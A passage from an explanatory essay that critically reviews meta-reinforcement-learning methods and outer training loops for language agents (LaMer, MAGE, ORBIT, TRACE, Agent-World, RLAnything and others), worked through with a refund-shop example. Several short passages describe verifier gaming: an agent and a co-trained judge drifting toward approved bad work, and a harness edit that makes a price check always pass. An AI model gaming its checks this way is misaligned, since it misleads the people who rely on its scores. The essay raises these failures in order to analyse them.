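Exploring yields 0.1 fewer expected successes than repeating A in the first attempt and 0.2 more in each of the others. If every attempt counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it, the total is $0.4 + 0.7(\gamma+\gamma^2)$ for exploring and $0.5(1+\gamma+\gamma^2)$ for repeating A. Exploring is therefore better only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.37.

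### How LaMer rewards a failed attempt

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version for language models called LaMer. A training trial consists of up to three attempts at the same task and ends as soon as one succeeds. After a failure, the environment returns to its initial state, and the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. It then tries again with the earlier attempts and reflections in its context.

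For the action at step $t$ of attempt $n$, the return is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the same attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the discounted reward of the whole later attempt $m$, and $N$ is the number of attempts, which are numbered from 0. LaMer gives a reward of 10 for a success and normally sets $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ to 0.6. Suppose the first two attempts fail and the third succeeds. Ignoring the discount within attempts, actions in the second attempt get a return of 6 and actions in the first get 3.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give them all 0. LaMer also trains the model on its reflections, using the reward from the attempt that follows each one. Passing reward back across attempts makes credit assignment harder, because a blunder in the first attempt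 gets the same 3.6 as a useful experiment.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the shopping site WebShop and two puzzles, Sokoban and MineSweeper. In Sokoban the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and in MineSweeper it uncovers a board without hitting a mine. They compared LaMer with several ordinary methods. The best of these was GiGPO, a method related to GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. To keep the amount of data equal, they gave each LaMer group eight trials of three attempts and each ordinary group 24 independent attempts.

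| Share of tasks solved within | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper, GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper, LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| WebShop, GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| WebShop, LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

With three attempts, LaMer was ahead by 12, 19 and 14 points. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) With one attempt, it was 8 points behind on MineSweeper and 6 behind on WebShop. This is the same pattern as in the two refund routes, so LaMer is the worse choice for an agent that gets only one chance.

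Extra attempts hardly helped the model trained with GiGPO, which solved 52% of MineSweeper boards on its first attempt and 55% within three. If every attempt at every board had an independent 52% chance of success, it would have solved 89% within three. Some boards may have been too hard for it, and it probably also repeated itself, since ordinary training left it with less varied trajectories than LaMer did. Asking the untrained model to reflect between attempts didn't help either. It solved 12.1% of Sokoban tasks within three attempts, compared with 12.9% without reflection, so the model had to learn how to use its own advice.

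The fourth environment, ALFWorld, consists of household tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained the model on four types of task and tested it on those and two others. Success rates on the two new types were higher with LaMer than after ordinary training: 81.0% compared with 58.1% for cooling an object, and 50.2% compared with 36.0% for placing two objects. These are large gains, but the new tasks use the same kinds of rooms and actions as the old ones. An agent that has learned to heat an object in a microwave has already learned most of the steps for cooling one in a fridge.

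### Training against a pool of opponents

LaMer's agent explores a world that doesn't react to its strategy. In a game against another player, an agent also has to work out how that player behaves. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to do this in *MAGE*. Its opponents in Tic-Tac-Toe included search programs, players with favourite patterns and players who moved at random. In Kuhn Poker, a three-card game, they ranged from conservative to aggressive. The agent plays the same opponent three times in a row without knowing its type, and writes a reflection after each game.

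MAGE rewards each attempt for its improvement on the previous one:

$$\mathcal{R}_n = R(\tau_n) - R(\tau_{n-1}), \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{R}_n = R(\tau_N)$$

where $R(\tau_n)$ is the result of attempt $n$ and $R(\tau_0)$ is 0. A success counts 10 and a failure −10. Two failures followed by a success therefore earn −10, 0 and 20, which add up to 10, the same total as three successes in a row. Before discounting, the agent can lose the first two games at no cost if that helps it win the third. In practice Yang and colleagues also discount later attempts by 0.6, so the early ones keep some weight.

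The advantages have to be computed separately for each opponent, because otherwise a win against a random player would look like better play than a draw against a strong one. When Yang and colleagues mixed opponents within a group, the success rate in Tic-Tac-Toe fell from 67.2% to 54.7%.

| Final success rate | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 41.4% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Kuhn Poker | 65.6% | 59.4% | 65.6% |
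| ALFWorld | 88.3% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Sokoban | 71.9% | 68.8% | 77.3% |
| WebShop | 79.7% | 70.3% | 100.0% |

Some of these differences are tiny. The scores are all consistent with a test of 128 cases, and if that was the size, MAGE beat LaMer on ALFWorld by two tasks. Kuhn Poker is almost useless for comparing the methods, because the untrained model already scored 64.8% and the theoretical maximum is 65.6%. The evidence for MAGE comes mainly from Tic-Tac-Toe and WebShop.

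In the table, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on Sokoban and WebShop, the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues found. This is not a direct replication, because Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before it acted and ran the rival method themselves. But the result suggests that LaMer's advantage depends a good deal on the set-up.

MAGE also did well against unfamiliar opponents. In Tic-Tac-Toe, its share of draws rose from 81.2% to 100% over successive games against a stronger search program than the one it had trained with, which is nearly impossible to beat. But MAGE had practised Tic-Tac-Toe thousands of times, so this doesn't show whether it could learn a game it had never seen.

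### Games the model has never seen

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. Using a method called ORBIT, they trained an agent on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They then tested it on Maze, where it sees only its immediate surroundings, and Mastermind, where it has to deduce a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses. ORBIT is simpler than LaMer and MAGE. The agent makes three attempts with the full record of earlier ones in its context, without being prompted to reflect, and the reward is the number of successes.

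The most useful baseline is another copy of Qwen3-8B, trained on the same five games but rewarded for single attempts.

| Success in the third attempt | Untrained | Rewarded for single attempts | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

Ordinary training made the model slightly worse at Mastermind, while ORBIT more than doubled its success rate. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn a habit of adapting and apply it to another game. Mastermind's similarity to Wordle, one of the training games, weakens this evidence a little, since both involve deducing a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses. None of the training games is that similar to Maze, where ordinary training accounts for 23 of the 33 points gained.

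Lin and colleagues also argue that ORBIT learned to explore. After a failed first attempt, it visited 4.69 new states in the second, compared with 1.64 for the untrained model. But the model trained on single attempts visited 4.11, so most of the extra exploration came from practising the games rather than from training across attempts.

A 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the average of the two tests. This probably overstates the smaller model's ability, because in the experiments on model size Lin and colleagues reported whichever saved version did best in the third attempt, and they seem to have picked it using the test games themselves. Larger models gained most in the third attempt and little in the first, which fits the idea that they use early attempts to gather information.

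### From games to search questions

In all these games, the environment signals whether the agent has succeeded. A real customer may never say, and a search engine gives no such signal. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, trained a model to answer a question by searching Wikipedia, reflect on its answer without feedback on whether it was right, and then search again. A verifier scores every answer during training, but the scores are never part of the model's input.

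With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method, MR-Search, answered an average of 46.0% of questions correctly across seven test sets, compared with 42.1% for Search-R1, which trains on single attempts. The gain was larger with a 3-billion-parameter model, where MR-Search averaged 41.4% and Search-R1 34.7%. Xiao and colleagues report these as relative gains of 9.2% and 19.3%. They also give a second average for the larger Search-R1 model, 43.5%, which, if correct, reduces MR-Search's gain from 3.9 percentage points to 2.5.

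Search-R1 improved only marginally when given extra attempts with the same reflection prompt, so the three attempts MR-Search makes on each question probably explain little of its advantage. Xiao and colleagues also tested the central idea of meta-reinforcement learning, which is to give early attempts credit for later answers. Removing that credit while keeping everything else the same lowered MR-Search's average from 46.0% to 43.8%, a real but modest effect compared with the gains in games.

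They also tried leaving the first two attempts unrewarded to encourage exploration, which resembles MAGE's emphasis on the last attempt. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.2% on a set of harder questions that need long searches, but fell on all seven other sets. This kind of reward is probably best reserved for tasks where a first attempt is unlikely to succeed.

### Room for more attempts

Every earlier attempt takes up space in the context. ORBIT's models could process about 32,000 tokens at once, so Lin and colleagues stopped at three attempts. A coding agent can use that many tokens in a single attempt.

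Shorter histories help, and they don't always lower performance much. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the reflections and dropped the records of the attempts, LaMer did slightly better in all three environments they tested, and its success rate on MineSweeper rose from 74.4% to 80.5%. Keeping only the records gave 69.5%. For MR-Search, keeping just the most recent attempt lowered the average by about 1.5 points. But a reflection leaves out details, and an agent that has misunderstood why it failed can no longer check the record of the attempt.

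Training also takes longer because the second attempt in a trial has to wait for the first, whereas ordinary attempts can all run at the same time. LaMer took about twice as long to train as ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts, even in environments that respond almost instantly.

Repeated attempts also only work if someone can reset the task. A builder can reset the copy of the refund shop but not the real one, where the agent could safely explore only with read tools such as `get_order`. To teach the agent this difference, a builder would have to penalize harmful actions in early attempts. A reward that depends only on the final result instead reinforces those actions when they help produce a good result.

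### Keeping the lessons

An agent loses what it has learned when its context ends. If it has discovered how a shop's payment service works, it has to discover this again for the next customer unless something carries the lesson over. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, use a second model for this, called the reflector. The reflector reads a batch of attempts at different tasks and rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent reads before every task. The agent's own weights never change, and it gets only one attempt at each task.

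During training, the reflector writes eight candidate prompts, the agent repeats the same batch with each one, and the candidates that lead to the most successes are reinforced. The reflector is then tested on types of task that were not in the training set, because on familiar types it could just reproduce a memorised prompt. The reflector and the agent are both versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows results in ALFWorld and in MiniHack, a set of small grid worlds, when the reflector reads three attempts at a time.

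| New type of task | Initial prompt | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, cool an object | 13.3% | 42.4% | 49.2% |
| ALFWorld, place two objects | 27.7% | 34.6% | 42.5% |
| MiniHack, dark room | 35.0% | 48.4% | 51.9% |
| MiniHack, read an item | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.4% |
| MiniHack, put on an item | 24.8% | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| MiniHack, zap | 10.4% | 18.8% | 14.1% |

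Most of the improvement over the initial prompt needed no training. Part of the improvement is an artefact, because each reflector's score comes from the best of ten prompts, chosen on the same tasks that produced the score. Both reflectors had this advantage, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing either with the initial prompt. Training added an average of 3.4 points with three attempts per batch and 8.5 with five. With five attempts, the trained reflector did better than the untrained one on all six types.

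Reflectors trained in MiniHack transferred inconsistently to ALFWorld. One trained on batches of five beat the untrained reflector on four of ALFWorld's six task types, raising the success rate on heating tasks from 21.9% to 40.6%. One trained on batches of three did worse than the untrained reflector on all six. Shalev and colleagues suspect that small batches too often contain no success to learn from.

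This design suits the refund desk better than making three attempts at the same kettle refund. The reflector could read Monday's cases and add to Tuesday's instructions that this shop's payment service needs the item number before the amount. The shop would still need a way to choose between prompts, because the experiment used a fixed set of test tasks to find the best one. Without one, a mistaken lesson would affect every customer until somebody noticed it, although a manager can read the prompt and delete the line.

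Storing these lessons in the weights would free up the context, but it would require further training after release. Lin and colleagues consider this kind of continual learning an open problem.

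## Loops that revise the tasks, the rewards and the harness

The reflector that Shalev and colleagues trained rewrites the agent's instructions after each batch of cases. An outer loop similarly revises the tasks, the rewards or the harness. It trains the agent for a while, measures where the agent still fails, looks for the cause, makes a change, and trains again.

Suppose the refund agent now completes 90% of simple cases but only 10% of cases with an expired card. The agent may never have learned to offer store credit. Alternatively, `issue_credit` may crash on some orders, the verifier may check for a refund where the policy requires credit, or the harness may truncate long tool results and drop the card's expiry date. More practice with expired cards helps only if the agent lacks the skill, so a loop's success depends heavily on diagnosing the cause correctly. Most published loops check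 for only one or two of these causes.

### Tasks written for the current agent

The simplest diagnosis is a success rate. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train two language models that both start from Qwen2.5-7B. One writes tasks, each with a checker or a reference answer, and the other attempts them. If the agent succeeds on a share $\hat{p}$ of a batch, the task writer's reward is

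$$R = e^{-\beta(\hat{p}-\alpha)^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward falls. Tasks that the agent solves half the time vary most in outcome, and they earn the full reward of 1. With $\beta = 10$, a batch that the agent always solves, or never solves, earns 0.08.

The task writer then trains on its own tasks, weighted in proportion to $e^R$. Guo and colleagues leave out batches with a success rate below 40% or above 60%. With $\beta = 10$, the remaining rewards lie between 0.90 and 1, so the weights differ by at most 10%. Selection therefore depends mostly on the cut-off, and the exact shape of the reward curve hardly matters unless $\beta$ is very large.

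Over ten epochs of training, the success rate on generated tasks rose from 13.8% and settled between about 40% and 60%. The agent's responses also grew from 137 tokens to 204 by the sixth epoch, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the tasks became harder. Neither trend is strong evidence, because an improving agent would also solve more tasks from a task writer that never changed, and responses can get longer for other reasons. The comparison with an untrained task writer, which also produced new tasks in every epoch, is more convincing. Training the writer improved the validation score on function calling by 12.3%, or about 5 points if that figure is relative.

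Guo and colleagues also prove that, with enough attempts, the reward correctly ranks tasks by how close their success rates are to the target. For two tasks with true success rates of 50% and 70%, their bound guarantees the right order 95% of the time only after 493 attempts at each. Actual errors will be rarer than the bound allows, but a ranking based on a handful of attempts is still mostly noise.

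The trained agent averaged 53.6% over five benchmarks, up from 33.0%. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, its score rose from 14.2% to 54.5%. But Guo and colleagues split those tasks into single steps and scored each step separately, so a score of 54.5% doesn't mean that the agent finished more than half of the tasks.

This reward is also high for tasks that the agent can only solve by guessing. Suppose the task writer invents a customer who owns two identical kettles and never reveals which one cracked. An agent that guesses will succeed half the time, so the task keeps earning the full reward although the agent can learn nothing from it. The same happens when half the reference answers in a batch are wrong. A builder could catch some of these cases by dropping tasks whose success rate stays near 50% however much the agent practises them.

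### Finding the missing skill

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) identifies what an agent is doing wrong, which a success rate doesn't show. A language model reads successful and failed attempts and lists the capabilities that the tasks require. It then goes through the attempts again and marks each capability as shown, lacking or not needed. The method keeps a capability if it is lacking at least 20 percentage points more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, and in at least 10% of all failures.

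Here is how that might look for 60 failed and 40 successful refund cases.

| Capability | Failures lacking it, where needed | Successes lacking it, where needed | Gap in points | Share of all failures | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the delivery date | 30 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 40 | 50% | Yes |
| Greets the customer by name | 45 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 5 | 75% | No |
| Splits a refund between two cards | 5 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 63 | 8% | No |

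An analysis of the failures alone would have ranked the missing greeting first. Comparing them with successes removes it, because successful attempts leave out the greeting almost as often. But the comparison relies on the verifier's labels of success and failure. If attempts that list every price instead of giving a straight answer pass, the comparison may never flag the missing straight answer.

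The analysis was fairly consistent across ten repetitions on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. Reasoning about structured data, completing multi-step tasks, and checking conditions before acting came up in all ten, and precise tool calls came up in eight. For each capability, another model writes a practice environment with the benchmark's tools and rules, in which success depends mainly on that capability. Reinforcement learning then trains a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, while the original weights stay fixed. When the model runs, a gate selects one adapter for each token.

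| Qwen3-30B-A3B | τ²-bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.9% | 26.0% |
| Reinforcement learning in the benchmark's own environment | 37.8% | – |
| Training in general synthetic environments | 38.4% | – |
| Optimised prompt that describes the capabilities | 39.6% | 31.0% |
| SWE-RL, a method for software agents | – | 32.6% |
| One capability adapter | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| All capability adapters | 48.2% | 41.0% |

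Much of the advantage seems to come from keeping the adapters separate. In the first version of the paper, Kang and colleagues also trained a single adapter on a mixture of all four environments. It scored 40.9% on τ²-bench, compared with 47.0% for separate adapters. The single adapter's score was only 2.5 points higher, or about four of the 164 tasks, than the score from training in general synthetic environments. Targeting the agent's weaknesses probably helps, but by less than the headline gain of 15 points.

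For the software tasks, Kang and colleagues diagnosed failures on SWE-smith, which is separate from the test. For τ²-bench, the failures they diagnosed appear to come from the same benchmark used for the final score, so the software result is more reliable.

### Going round more than once

Kang and colleagues describe a single pass, but *Agent-World*, which mines its databases from the web, repeats the diagnosis. In each round, the agent attempts newly written tasks in five environments from each of 20 categories. A diagnosis model reads the failed attempts, error statistics and tool descriptions, then ranks the weak environments and writes guidelines for new tasks. The system enlarges those environments' databases, generates the tasks and continues reinforcement learning on them. The team ran two rounds, starting from its own 14-billion-parameter model and from an 8-billion-parameter model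 already trained in EnvScaler's environments.

| Model | Test | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-World 14B | τ²-bench | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.4 |
| Agent-World 14B | BFCL V4 (function calling) | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.8 |
| Agent-World 14B | MCP-Mark, database tasks | 29.5 | 36.3 | 38.1 |
| EnvScaler 8B | τ²-bench | 37.9 | 40.2 | 41.6 |
| EnvScaler 8B | BFCL V4 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
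| EnvScaler 8B | MCP-Mark, database tasks | 9.5 | 13.9 | 15.1 |

Every score rose in both rounds, and the loop also worked on a model from another project. Each gain was smaller in the second round, at about a quarter to three fifths of the first-round gain. If each later round added half as much as the one before, all later rounds together would add only about as much as the second did. Two rounds are too few to tell whether the gains would shrink at that rate.

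The table also compares each round only with the previous one. A copy of the model trained for just as long on randomly chosen new tasks might have improved too, and without that comparison we can't tell how much the diagnosis contributed. Some of the diagnosed weaknesses may be bugs in the tools, since *Agent-World* keeps a tool if it passes more than half of its tests. However, it also requires a test agent to solve each task in at least two of five tries, which should remove the tasks that such bugs make impossible.

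The project's reported τ²-bench averages are not directly comparable with those of rival models. The project's averages, 61.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 65.4% for the larger one, match the mean of only the retail and telecom scores. The rival averages also include the airline tasks, which are usually harder. With all three domains included, the project's models would average 54.6% and 60.9%, still well ahead of EnvScaler's 37.9%.

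Adding environments had diminishing returns as well. As their number grew from 0 to 1,978, the average over four tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with most of the gain coming by 500. Half of the rise came from the web search test, which went from 7.0% to 47.0%. The scores at zero environments match those of the untrained Qwen3-8B, but the project's models also train on 40,000 demonstrations before reinforcement learning, so the demonstrations may account for some of the rise.

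### A judge that learns along with the agent

In the loops described so far, the tasks change but the reward stays fixed. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model that judges the agent's steps. When both models are trained, the agent could learn to produce bad work that the judge learns to approve. The system relies on the environment's own check of the final outcome to prevent this.

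The judge reads each step three times and votes +1 for a useful step or −1 for a poor one. The reward for step $i$ is

$$R_i = O + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} S_{i,j}$$

where $O$ is +1 if the attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed, and $S_{i,j}$ is the judge's $j$-th vote on the step.

| The judge's votes on a step | Reward if the attempt succeeded | Reward if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Three good | 2 | 0 |
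| Two good, one bad | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| One good, two bad | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| Three bad | 0 | −2 |

The judge's score can cancel the outcome reward but not reverse it, so a step in a failed attempt never scores higher than a step in a successful one. A judge that praised everything would do little harm. Every step would earn 2 in a success and 0 in a failure, and because the update compares attempts with one another, these rewards would work like an ordinary outcome reward.

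The outcome also trains the judge. Each vote receives a reward of $R_i \times S_{i,j}$, which is never negative for a good vote in a successful attempt or a bad vote in a failed one. Suppose the agent refunds the kettle correctly, and the judge gives the agent's check of the delivery date one good vote and two bad ones. The good vote receives 0.67 and each bad vote receives −0.67, so the judge learns to vote in line with the outcome even when most of its votes went the other way. When all three votes agree, they receive the same reward, and the judge learns nothing from that step.

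This training can mislead the judge in long cases. If the agent opens the wrong order at step 3 and then takes forty sensible steps, the judge gets a higher reward for rating those forty steps bad. It can still learn that they are useful if similar steps appear in enough successful attempts. When every attempt in a group fails, $O$ is −1 for all of them, so all the differences in reward come from the judge. The agent can then learn even from tasks where it fails every attempt, but the judge's mistakes also affect it most on those tasks. A faulty outcome check mistrains both models. If the refund shop's verifier accepts price lists, the judge will learn to approve of them too.

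The system also uses a language model to revise tasks, making a task harder if the agent solves it more than 80% of the time and easier if the agent solves it less than 20% of the time. To make a task harder, the model uses a summary of the steps that the judge criticised. The harder version replaces the original only if the agent solves it less often than the original but still more than 20% of the time, which rules out impossible tasks. Computer tasks are more difficult to change because a new goal needs a new verifier. For these, the system mostly adds or removes hints, and the team prepared altered versions of 47 of the 230 training tasks in advance.

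| What training changes | Computer tasks, training categories | Computer tasks, other categories | Household tasks, familiar | Household tasks, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4% | 16.1% | 39.0% | 44.9% |
| Agent | 48.3% | 19.8% | 51.1% | 59.3% |
| Agent and judge | 49.6% | 20.0% | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| Agent, judge and tasks | 52.1% | 21.3% | 60.2% | 63.6% |

The 230 computer tasks in the first column of scores seem to be the training tasks, so the columns for other categories and unfamiliar tasks are better evidence. In both, training the agent with a fixed judge produced more than 70% of the total gain. Training the judge as well added 0.2 points on other categories and 2.5 on unfamiliar tasks, and revising the tasks added 1.3 and 1.8. A builder with limited time would therefore gain most from getting the ordinary training working first.

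### Rewriting the harness

*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat et al., 2026) describes several systems in which a language model rewrites the harness and leaves the agent's weights fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine maintains a population of agents that edit their own source code, and it keeps the best versions. Hyperagents also lets the system edit the procedure that proposes the edits. According to *SIA*, these systems mostly improve routine software, such as the code that reads the model's answers or retries failed calls, and rarely add reasoning that the model could not already produce.

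Changing the prompt can still be effective. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, optimising the prompt raised the τ²-bench score by 6.7 points without any training, a larger gain than reinforcement learning produced in the benchmark's own environment. The refund shop should probably try optimising its prompt before it trains a model.

Hebbar and colleagues at Hexo Labs combine harness changes with weight updates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the full record of attempts by an agent that uses gpt-oss-120b. Claude then either rewrites the agent's harness or picks a training algorithm and starts a run. In all three published tasks, Claude began with the harness and switched to weight updates when progress stalled.

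| Task (higher is better) | First harness | Best harness, weights fixed | After weight updates | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying Chinese criminal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Speed of a program for graphics processors | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Removing noise from gene-expression data | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

The most striking result is for speed, where harness changes barely helped but weight updates cut the running time from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds. The legal result is harder to trust, because during weight updates the system rewarded each generated program for its accuracy on the same test cases used for the final score. The harness had also built a conventional text classifier by then, and much of the 50.0% probably reflects that classifier's accuracy.

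These results also don't show that an agent needs both kinds of change. The weight updates came after the harness search and added many more attempts, and the comparison includes no run with weight updates alone. In the gene-expression task, the improvement after the first weight update came from two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones. Hebbar and colleagues present this as knowledge that the harness search had never found, but a harness could also contain those two lines, so a longer search might have found them.

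Hebbar and colleagues warn that the harness and the weights both adapt to the same fixed verifier, and that the result may be fragile when either changes. In the refund shop, a harness edit could append the full price list to every message. The search for "40" would always succeed, and the model would have no reason to learn to state the amount itself. If somebody later removed the edit, customers would get no amount at all.

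### How long the gains last

None of these projects documents a long series of rounds.

| System | What the loop changes | Rounds | Where gains slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GenEnv* | Tasks | 10 epochs | The validation score levelled off during training |
| *TRACE* | Practice environments, one per capability | 1 | Still rising at 5,120 attempts |
| *Agent-World* | Tasks and databases | 2 | The second round added less in all six comparisons |
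| *RLAnything* | Judge and tasks | Changes throughout training | – |
| *SIA* | Harness and weights | Several harness versions, then weight updates | Harness changes alone stalled on all three tasks |

*Agent-World* calls its method continuous self-evolution, but it reports only two rounds. The results support the narrower claim that one or two rounds of targeted practice can improve an agent that has already had a lot of training. It is unclear whether a tenth round would still help. The diagnosis could run out of weaknesses it can detect, or the generated tasks could drift away from the work the agent is meant to do.

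### Agents that do the training

In most of these systems, people wrote the loop and language models filled in parts of it. A coding agent can now also write and run much of the training code. NVIDIA published a demonstration in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked with GPT 5.5 on a rented machine with one graphics processor. Codex installed the training software, downloaded a small vision model and fixed errors until a training step ran. This took 40 minutes to an hour.

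A person then asked it to use an existing environment as a reference for building a new one, in which a model counts stars of different colours in an image. In the next prompt, the person told it to measure the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a model with 2 billion parameters, and raise it within five hours. Accuracy on the counting task rose from 25.0% to 96.9%.

That is a useful amount of work to delegate, but the task suited the agent well. A program draws the stars, so it can produce any number of examples with correct counts. The person had also chosen supervised fine-tuning, so the agent didn't need to design a reward that stays reliable under reinforcement learning. The agent had three prepared sets of instructions, on using the machine, keeping notes and running experiments. Both accuracy figures are consistent with a test of only 32 images, on which the model would have gone from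 8 correct answers to 31.

The demonstration also comes from the company that makes the hardware and training libraries, and the agent that trained the model had built the test environment too. An independent evaluation would keep the final test hidden from the agent, include tasks whose answers a program can't generate, and give human engineers the same model and computing budget. It would also report failed runs, since one success doesn't show how often the agent succeeds.

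NVIDIA leaves the goals, the review of results and the final decisions to researchers. In another part of the demonstration, the agent implemented an algorithm from a research paper and started a 10-hour training run to validate it. Starting the run is much easier than confirming that the implementation is correct. Building the refund shop would also require judgements that star counting doesn't, such as whether a message that lists every price should pass.

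## What more environments buy, and what transfers

Outer loops keep adding tasks and environments, and every addition costs money. The builder of the refund agent could write more cases for the same shop, have the agent attempt each case more often, or build a second shop. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, call these task scaling, trajectory scaling and environment scaling. They treat an environment as a set of executable rules, so a customer with an expired card is only a new task, while a shop whose refunds need a manager's approval is a new environment. Two shops with different code count as one environment if they respond identically to everything the agent tries.

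Zhang and colleagues argue in a position paper that more practice under fixed rules can't replace practice under new ones. Testing this claim requires experiments that increase one quantity while holding the others fixed.

### Three separate sweeps

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, using Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the main one, the 8-billion-parameter model solved mathematics problems with a Python tool. They varied the number of environments from 8 to 256, tasks from 320 to 10,240, and attempts at each pairing of task and environment from 1 to 32. They changed one quantity at a time, keeping the others at 256 environments, 10,240 tasks or 8 attempts, and trained three times at each setting.

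They measure performance as

$$L = -\ln(\text{success rate})$$

on tasks outside the training set. A success rate of 30% gives a loss of 1.20, 60% gives 0.51, and a perfect score gives 0. For each quantity $D$ they then fit the curve

$$L(D) = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large $D$ becomes, here about 0.10. The rest is reducible, and doubling $D$ multiplies it by $2^{-\alpha}$. The last column applies this formula to an agent that currently succeeds 30% of the time.

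| Quantity doubled | Exponent $\alpha$ | Reducible loss left | Success rate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 ± 0.03 | 75% | 39% |
| Tasks | 0.26 ± 0.02 | 84% | 36% |
| Attempts per pairing | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 93% | 33% |

He and colleagues report the same order in all 21 settings they tried. These include PPO as well as GRPO, two other model families, and work on software, websites, apps and search. In the 13 settings for which they print exponents, the values run from 0.35 to 0.46 for environments, 0.21 to 0.28 for tasks and 0.09 to 0.13 for attempts. They claim only the order and warn that the values may change with larger models or different training data. They also found that adding tasks brought almost no improvement when there were few environments.

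The order is plausible because another attempt at the kettle case mostly improves the agent's estimate of which actions work in a situation it has already seen, while a new environment requires it to handle different tools and responses.

### Figures that do not fit together

The fitted values don't match He and colleagues' own preliminary measurements, which is a good reason not to rely on them. Before the main sweeps, they tested the same model on the same kind of problem to choose the value at which to hold each quantity fixed. Going from 256 to 512 environments raised the model's success rate from 31.2% to 31.5%. The fitted curve implies a rise to about 41%, and their combined formula, in which environments account for only part of the loss, implies a rise to about 34%. The mismatch also appears within the range of the main sweep. Going from 64 to 256 environments raised the success rate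 from 28.1% to 31.2%, while the curve implies a rise to 47%.

The runs were also less evenly matched than the paper suggests. Each supposedly used 256,000 different pairings of task and environment, so that only the variety changed. But 10,240 tasks and 8 environments can form only 81,920 pairings, so the runs with the fewest environments must have repeated many of them. The runs with the fewest tasks must have done the same, so the repetition needn't favour environments over tasks, but both exponents partly measure the benefit of repeating less.

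### A second shop or another version of the first

He et al. count two environments as different if they differ in their tools, data layout, responses to calls, or verifier interface. All 256 environments in the mathematics experiment are versions of a single Python server, so the exponent of 0.41 doesn't measure the value of new worlds. One version keeps variables between calls, another discards them, and a third cuts off its output after 200 characters.

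For the refund agent, a version of the shop that returns orders in pages of ten would be this kind of variant, while a pharmacy with its own products, records and rules would be a new world. To compare the two, He and colleagues kept the number of environments at 64 and changed how many worlds (software projects, apps or websites) they came from.

| Worlds × versions of each | Software | Apps | Websites |
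|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 18.0% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 × 32 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 28.5% |
| 4 × 16 | 25.2% | 35.6% | 31.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 26.1% | 36.5% | – |

This is the study's best evidence because it doesn't depend on a fitted curve. The software and app tests also used projects and apps that were absent from training, so the gains carried over to new worlds. Adding a second world raised scores by more than 4 points on every test. Going from four to eight added only 0.9 points, although some of that slowdown may come from having fewer versions of each world.

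When they fitted separate exponents to these results, they got 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for versions. The exponent for tasks was 0.24 to 0.27 in the same domains, so doubling the versions helped about as much as doubling the tasks. In a separate test on the mathematics problems, changing only the starting data gave an exponent of 0.07. These results support Zhang and colleagues on new worlds but weaken their wider claim, because their definition of environment scaling includes changing the tool interface.

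The experiments covered at most 11 worlds, so they provide little evidence of what a hundredth world would add. The flattening curve in *Agent-World* suggests that each added environment eventually helps less.

### What a doubling costs

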